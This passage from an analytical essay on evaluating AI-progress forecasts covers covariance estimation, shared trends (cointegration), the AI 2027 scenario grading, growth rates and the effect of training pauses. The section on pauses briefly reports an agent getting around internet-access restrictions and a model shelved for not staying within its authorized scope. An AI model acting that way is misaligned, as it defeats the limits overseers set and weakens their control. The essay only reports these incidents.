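Companies also train for particular tests. In the 2025 survey, some respondents expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies had staff dedicated to raising them. Once a company stops caring about a benchmark, it puts that effort elsewhere, and the top score may stop rising.

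### Estimating a covariance matrix from few rounds

Even if the correlations were perfectly stable, an evaluator would need enough rounds to estimate them. In the first two years of the invented panel from the opening section, the benchmark errors were −1 and +3, and the revenue errors were +2 and +4. The variances are 8 and 2, and the covariance is 4. The correlation is 4/√(8 × 2) = 1, because any two points lie on a straight line.

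The matrix has no inverse, since its determinant is 8 × 2 − 4² = 0. The benchmark error minus twice the revenue error is −5 in both years, so the estimated variance of this combination is zero. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so it would be infinite if the combination came to −4 in the third year. With seven indicators, the matrix has no inverse whenever there are seven rounds or fewer, because some combination of the errors is always constant across those rounds.

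One more round makes the matrix invertible, but not reliable. If errors are normally distributed and the evaluator estimates the matrix from n earlier rounds of p indicators, the average D² of a new round is too large by a factor of

(n − 1)/(n − p − 2).

With seven indicators, the factor is 9 after ten rounds, 1.7 after 20 and 1.2 after 50. For the German forecasts described earlier, which cover eight variables, the factor is 1.9 with 20 years of data, but with ten years the denominator is zero and the average is infinite. This supports the suspicion that the very large distances in the ten-year version came mainly from the small sample.

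Waiting longer won't help much with AI surveys, because seven benchmarks that saturate within three years will never provide ten annual rounds. The evaluator therefore has to supply some of the information from outside the surveys.

One way is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix S with a simpler target matrix T:

S* = (1 − w)S + wT.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the target T often keeps the estimated variances but sets the covariances to zero. With w = 0.5, the covariance in the two-year example falls from 4 to 2, the correlation becomes 0.5 and the matrix has an inverse. Shrinkage assumes that the target is roughly right and that past errors still help predict future ones. It is weak here because two rounds always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so the shrunk correlation is always 1 − w or −(1 − w). Statisticians can choose w from the data when they have dozens of observations.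 AI Digest's survey has only one completed round, so there isn't yet an estimated matrix to shrink.

An alternative is a one-factor matrix based on the evidence on general capability. Each indicator has a loading λ, its correlation with the common factor, and the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. For seven indicators, this means estimating seven loadings instead of 21 correlations. The single correlation of 0.6 in the earlier joint scores is a special case in which every loading is 0.77.

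Unequal loadings can change the result considerably. If RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench have loadings of 0.9 because all three involve programming, while OSWorld and FrontierMath have loadings of 0.5, the average correlation is 0.54, slightly lower than before. But the panel's D² on the five benchmarks rises from 1.4 to 2.7, because the panel underestimated Cybench and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and these loadings imply that errors on the two are usually in the same direction. The no-change forecast has a D² of 5.1, so the panel's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.9.

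This approach assumes that only the common factor connects the indicators. Krakauer's results cast some doubt on that. After he removed the first component, the correlation was still +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and −0.80 between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. Some of the negative correlations are an artefact of the method. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains must sum to almost zero for each model, so the remaining correlations average about −0.25 even without further structure. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The individual correlations still vary widely, and not all of them are stable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13 between his second and third periods.

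The loadings in a one-factor matrix for forecast errors also come from correlations across models. None of these studies includes revenue or public concern, so the evaluator would have to invent the loadings for those two indicators.

The simplest alternative is to calculate the joint score for a range of correlations. It requires no estimate, only a judgement about which values are plausible. For the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, with the original baselines and scaled errors, the results are:

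| Correlation | D², survey median | D², no change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 7.64 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 4.00 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.41 | 3.44 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.75 | 4.40 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.45 | 6.95 | 1.3 |

The survey median does better in every row, so an evaluator can report that result without knowing the correlation. But the size of its advantage depends on the correlation, with the ratio falling from 10.5 to 1.3 across the rows. The survey's D² also passes 5, the value expected from five indicators, at a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9.

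The table assumes that all pairs have the same correlation, so the one-factor example with unequal loadings is a useful addition. For the current AI surveys, a range of equal correlations plus one or two such examples seems better than shrinkage or a single one-factor matrix, because readers can see which conclusions depend on the evaluator's choice. The evaluator should fix the range before the outcomes are known. Otherwise they could stop at 0.3 for a panel they favour and continue to 0.9 for other panels.

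## Whether AI indicators share one trend

Correlations describe how closely indicators move together from one year to the next. But saying that AI is advancing at three quarters of the expected pace uses one number for all the indicators, which assumes that benchmark scores, revenue and the rest progress at similar rates, relative to expectations, over many years.

### Moving together and staying together

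Economists call a series integrated if its changes vary around a stable average but its level has nothing to return to, so an unusually good year raises it permanently. Two integrated series x and y are cointegrated if there is a number β for which

zₜ = xₜ − βyₜ

keeps returning to a stable level. Robert Engle and Clive Granger gave this idea its standard form in 1987. For p indicators, a single shared trend requires p − 1 independent stable combinations, so the seven numerical indicators in AI Digest's 2025 survey would need six.

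AI revenue and capability may share a trend. AI Futures Project estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If that relationship is stable, log₁₀(revenue) − ECI/15 has no trend, and revenue can run ahead of capability only temporarily. A rough check gives a similar ratio, with revenue growing tenfold for every 18 points. OpenAI led with $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, when the record ECI was about 142, and Anthropic led with around $65 billion in late summer 2026, when the project put the ECI at 161. Two dates can't show whether the ratio is stable, however.

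Cointegration differs from correlation in what happens at long horizons. Suppose that two indicators share a randomly moving trend and that each also has temporary deviations of its own. Two other indicators have separate trends whose yearly changes have a correlation of 0.5. With suitable variances, forecasters who know the current trends will make these errors:

| Horizon | Shared trend: correlation of errors | Shared trend: typical gap between errors | Separate trends: correlation of errors | Separate trends: typical gap between errors |
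|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 years | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The one-year errors are identical in both cases, so an evaluator can't use them to tell whether the indicators share a trend. The correlation between observed yearly changes is misleading here, because it is only 0.33 even for the indicators that do share a trend. An evaluator who uses one year's "pace of progress" to predict where every indicator will be in 2030 is assuming that they share a trend, as in the shared-trend columns.

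Steady growth in two indicators is not evidence that they share a trend either. If the ECI rises by exactly 15 points a year and a country's population grows by exactly 1 percent a year, some combination of the ECI and the logarithm of population is constant, although the two are unrelated. Only changes of pace are informative, because if indicators share a trend, the others should eventually follow when one speeds up or slows down. The ECI covers about five years and contains one clear change of pace, which is far too little data for a formal test.

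### The AI 2027 grading

AI Futures Project's grading of its AI 2027 scenario depends more openly than any other evaluation on the assumption that AI indicators share one trend. For each quantitative prediction, AI Futures Project estimates a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, which gives a multiplier of roughly 0.4. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors gives the project's own figure as 44 percent.

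The multipliers for other indicators vary widely:

| Indicator | Pace relative to AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | about 1.16 (implied by the published average for revenue and valuation) |
| METR's 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of the project's model | 1.04 |
| The same horizon, compared with the curve first published | 0.66 |
| Valuation | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | about 0.2 (share of the predicted gain, a new calculation) |
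| Speed-up of AI research by AI | 0.17 |

The two figures for METR's horizon compare the same data with different versions of the forecast, because the project had published the wrong curve. The multiplier of 0.17 makes a correction to the starting point look like slow progress. After publishing the scenario, its authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. They now think the speed-up has grown about as fast as predicted, but from that lower starting point.

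In February 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Its aggregates ranged from 58 to 66 percent when it combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories. When it combined the individual predictions directly, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. The project notes in a footnote that seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less important for tracking progress. Computing power was mostly on pace. If those seven predictions averaged 100 percent of the scenario's pace, the other eight must have averaged 53 percent to give an overall mean of 75 percent.

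The weights make a large difference because the indicators are moving at different paces. The scenario has AI take over coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Stretching the time since April 2025 moves the coding milestone to about May 2027 at 84 percent of the scenario's pace, or to about April 2028 at 58 percent. Superintelligence moves to mid-2028 or early 2030, respectively. These dates are new calculations, and they ignore the slower growth in computing power that the project expects.

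Multipliers can differ over less than a year even if the indicators share a trend, because temporary deviations matter a lot over such a short period. For example, the valuation multiplier rose from 0.44 to about 1 within a few months as investors paid more for AI companies. If the indicators share a trend, these differences should shrink as the record gets longer, so testing for one requires grading the same predictions again over several years.

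The project graded the scenario again with a different set of predictions. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75 percent, and the August estimate is 70 to 90 percent. For August, the project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also split the speed-up of AI research into separate public and internal estimates. An unknown part of the increase from 65 percent therefore comes from these changes rather than from faster progress.

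Public attention to AI was the scenario's biggest miss in August. The survey used to measure it shows no increase, but AI seems much more prominent to the authors than a year earlier, so they wonder whether they chose a poor measure. They may have, but an evaluator who replaces the indicators that diverge from the rest will end up with a set that appears to share one trend, whether or not AI indicators in general do.

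Shared trends also affect how much weight to give agreement between methods. The project estimated when AI will automate coding by separately extrapolating METR's time horizon, company revenue and the speed-up of programming. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, somewhat more confident. If the indicators share a trend, however, this agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

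### Growth in each indicator's own units

An evaluator without a pace multiplier can compare the growth rates of individual indicators. Even a single indicator's growth rate depends on the period measured. The table below gives doubling times for the 50 percent time horizon from METR's January 2026 figures, which METR later revised slightly. The last two columns are new calculations that start from five hours, the best model's time horizon when Cotra made her 2026 forecasts.

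| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Five hours after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5-fold | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

A panel that forecast 34 hours would look too bold, about right or far too cautious, depending on which row the evaluator used as the expected trend.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cointegration requires a fixed β, but even if the horizon and the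 ECI had a stable relationship on Fithian's difficulty scale, the number of ECI points per doubling would still vary along METR's scale.

In November, METR published a new assessment whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even AI capability alone may therefore follow more than one trend.

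Here is how fast other indicators have grown. The growth rates for adoption and public concern, and all the doubling times, are new calculations.

| Indicator | Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 | 11.9-fold | 102 days |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025 | 4.8-fold | 162 days |
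| Global corporate investment in AI | $253 billion in 2024, $582 billion in 2025 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | 1.35-fold | 2.3 years |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% to 0.625% | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. The company reported these figures itself, but it has legal obligations to investors. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that growth slowed in the third quarter, and expects it to pick up again. The combined annualized figure comes from Epoch AI, and the investment totals come from Stanford HAI. The adoption figures come from a US Census Bureau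 survey, as reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026.

The figure for public concern is the least reliable. In a poll of 1,000 people, an increase from 0.45 to 0.625 percent represents fewer than two additional respondents.

### One driver or several

One reason to expect a shared trend is that investment and capability reinforce each other. Investors pay for computing power, which makes models more capable. More capable models attract customers, whose payments bring in more investment. This loop would connect most of the indicators, and it could also explain why adoption and revenue lag behind capability. Indicators can share a trend despite a lag if the lag is constant. For example, if use at work always followed capability by two years, it would speed up and slow down two years after capability did.

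Anthropic's accounts partly support this. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, computing costs fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. Revenue grew faster than computing costs, but a company can't spend twice its revenue on computing forever, so the ratio may have been returning to a sustainable level. The figures also fit two unrelated trends that happened to cross.

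METR's study of AI development at Anthropic, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), provides stronger evidence against a fixed link between computing power and capability. On the company's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, the same growth in computing now goes with faster growth in capability, and β has changed. METR cautions that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

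Supply limits could make the trends diverge further. AI companies must reserve much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know demand, and Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Revenue could stall while computing capacity kept growing, or demand could exceed what the company can serve. METR saw no sign of a major constraint from algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

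Revenue can grow very quickly while the share of firms using AI hardly changes, because existing customers can spend more. Anthropic reports that customers who were already paying in the previous year now spend about nine times as much in total. The share of firms using AI also can't exceed 100 percent, and Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of organizations in an international survey already used AI in 2025. In almost every business function, however, fewer than 10 percent used AI agents. Regulation may slow adoption in hospitals or banks without affecting benchmark scores.

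The evidence on research work is harder to interpret. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and AI's performance inside companies is growing, which would rule out a constant delay. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a self-reported assessment, estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by a constant amount, the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.5 to 4.6 months (a new, rough calculation). That is similar to METR's recent trend, although the tasks are much shorter than METR's results would suggest.

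Naam's finding covers June to October and only tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Agents may have improved quickly on difficult tasks while becoming reliable more slowly, so both results could be right. OpenAI also reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that runs finished models. If the mix of tasks changed between March and October, that could explain part of the improvement.

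Public concern is the weakest candidate for the shared trend. Poll respondents name the country's most important problem, so a recession or a war can push AI down the list however capable it becomes. On current evidence, an evaluator could reasonably treat benchmarks as sharing a trend and test whether revenue belongs with them, but should keep adoption and public concern separate.

### Pauses and withheld models

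AI companies can also change a trend deliberately. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in its filing that it had also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

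A short pause has little effect on an annual survey. At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about 0.6 points. A three-month delay would leave ECI about 3.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been and, if METR's horizon doubles every four months, the horizon about 40 percent lower. These figures assume that the whole industry stops. If only one company does, another may set the next record. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

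The effect of a pause could be temporary or permanent. If researchers keep working on methods during the pause and catch up afterwards, the old relationship between the indicators returns. If they don't catch up, capability stays below its former path while revenue from existing models keeps growing, and the evaluator has to estimate a new level for the combination of indicators.

Surveys usually count published scores, so when a company shelves a release, the public record may show no progress while the company's internal models keep improving. METR's study found a 1.9-fold acceleration, higher than the 1.7-fold Anthropic had reported, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Survey organizers should decide before the forecasts come in whether scores from unreleased models count.

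### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August 2026 AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its authors had not previously settled the question. Some had assumed this, but the project's documentation implied the opposite. Taken literally, the condition already failed in 2026, so none of these forecasts could be scored. A usable condition needs to define a slowdown, for example as "the company with the best ECI score trains no new frontier model for 60 days".

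Scoring only the years without a pause introduces a bias, because companies are more likely to pause when progress is fast and alarming. Suppose very fast progress has a 30 percent chance of happening if nobody intervenes, and companies pause in 60 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others. The probability of a year without a pause is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 75 percent, and progress is very fast in only 0.12/0.75 = 16 percent of those years.

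A forecaster who correctly gives a 30 percent chance of very fast progress in a world without pauses will therefore appear too bold. AI Futures Project seems to mean this kind of forecast. Under a proper scoring rule, though, she would get a better expected score by answering 16 percent, the chance of very fast progress given that companies happen not to pause. Question writers have to specify which of the two probabilities they want. Nobody can observe the no-pause outcome in years when companies do pause, so scoring the first kind of forecast would depend on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

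Evaluators can use every year by asking for three probabilities: the chance of a pause, the chance of very fast progress given a pause, and the chance of very fast progress given no pause. They then add the log score for the pause question to the log score for whichever conditional question applies. In the example, a forecaster who gets the probabilities right and sees a slow year without a pause scores −ln 0.75 − ln 0.84 = 0.46. This is the log score of her joint forecast, so she can't expect to gain by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe.

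Unconditional forecasts should not be adjusted for pauses. AI Digest asked what the best scores would be without telling respondents to assume there would be no pauses, so they could have allowed for the possibility. Mowshowitz says explicitly in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace. A forecaster who ignored this possibility made a mistake, even if she was right about the technology.

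### Scoring without a shared trend

The simplest alternative is to score groups of indicators separately. For the 2025 survey, the benchmarks can keep the earlier correlation of 0.6, while revenue and public concern each form their own group. These are the squared distances, using the original baselines and logarithms for the last two:

| Group | Survey median | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 1.41 | 3.44 |
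| Revenue | 0.27 | 2.32 |
| Public concern | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the groups are independent, the totals are 2.17 and 5.85, so the panel does better by a factor of 2.7. The separate scores are more useful because they show that the panel did much better than a no-change forecast on revenue and much worse on public concern. They would also preserve the pattern in Cotra's 2025 forecasts, which were too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue. Planned Obsolescence calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom. With a single pace multiplier, the two errors would partly cancel.

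Another option is to choose a suitable baseline for each indicator. Predicting no change is a reasonable baseline for public concern but far too easy to beat for revenue. AI companies' revenue grew about 3.2-fold in 2024, and applying that rate to the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $15 billion for the end of 2025, close to the panel's $16 billion. Measured in logarithms, the panel's error is only 9 percent smaller than the trend's, so most of the panel's apparent skill on revenue came from expecting recent growth to continue.

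Using a separate baseline for each indicator gives the evaluator a lot of freedom, as METR's three doubling times show. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule for extending each trend when the survey opens. The evaluator should also avoid dividing forecasters' errors by the baseline's error in a single round, because a trend that happens to be almost exactly right makes every forecaster look terrible.

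Surveys could also ask for growth rates directly, as AI Digest's 2026 edition does for METR's time horizon. Asking how many times revenue will multiply, for example, reduces the error from an outdated starting figure. Asking for growth rates would also have separated the starting level from the growth rate in AI 2027's forecast of AI's contribution to research. Its authors now think the growth rate was about right but the starting level was wrong.

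Errors in a growth rate compound. If a panel expects a doubling time of 131 days and the true one is 89, its forecast of the level is too low by a factor of 2.5 after one year and 6.2 after two. An official who needs to know the level should therefore see both scores. The question should also name the start and end dates, because a doubling time from a fitted trend depends on which older models the fit includes. The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%, so the change in log-odds is a better measure than a growth multiple. It is safer to ask for the level of public concern, because a few respondents can noticeably change its growth rate.
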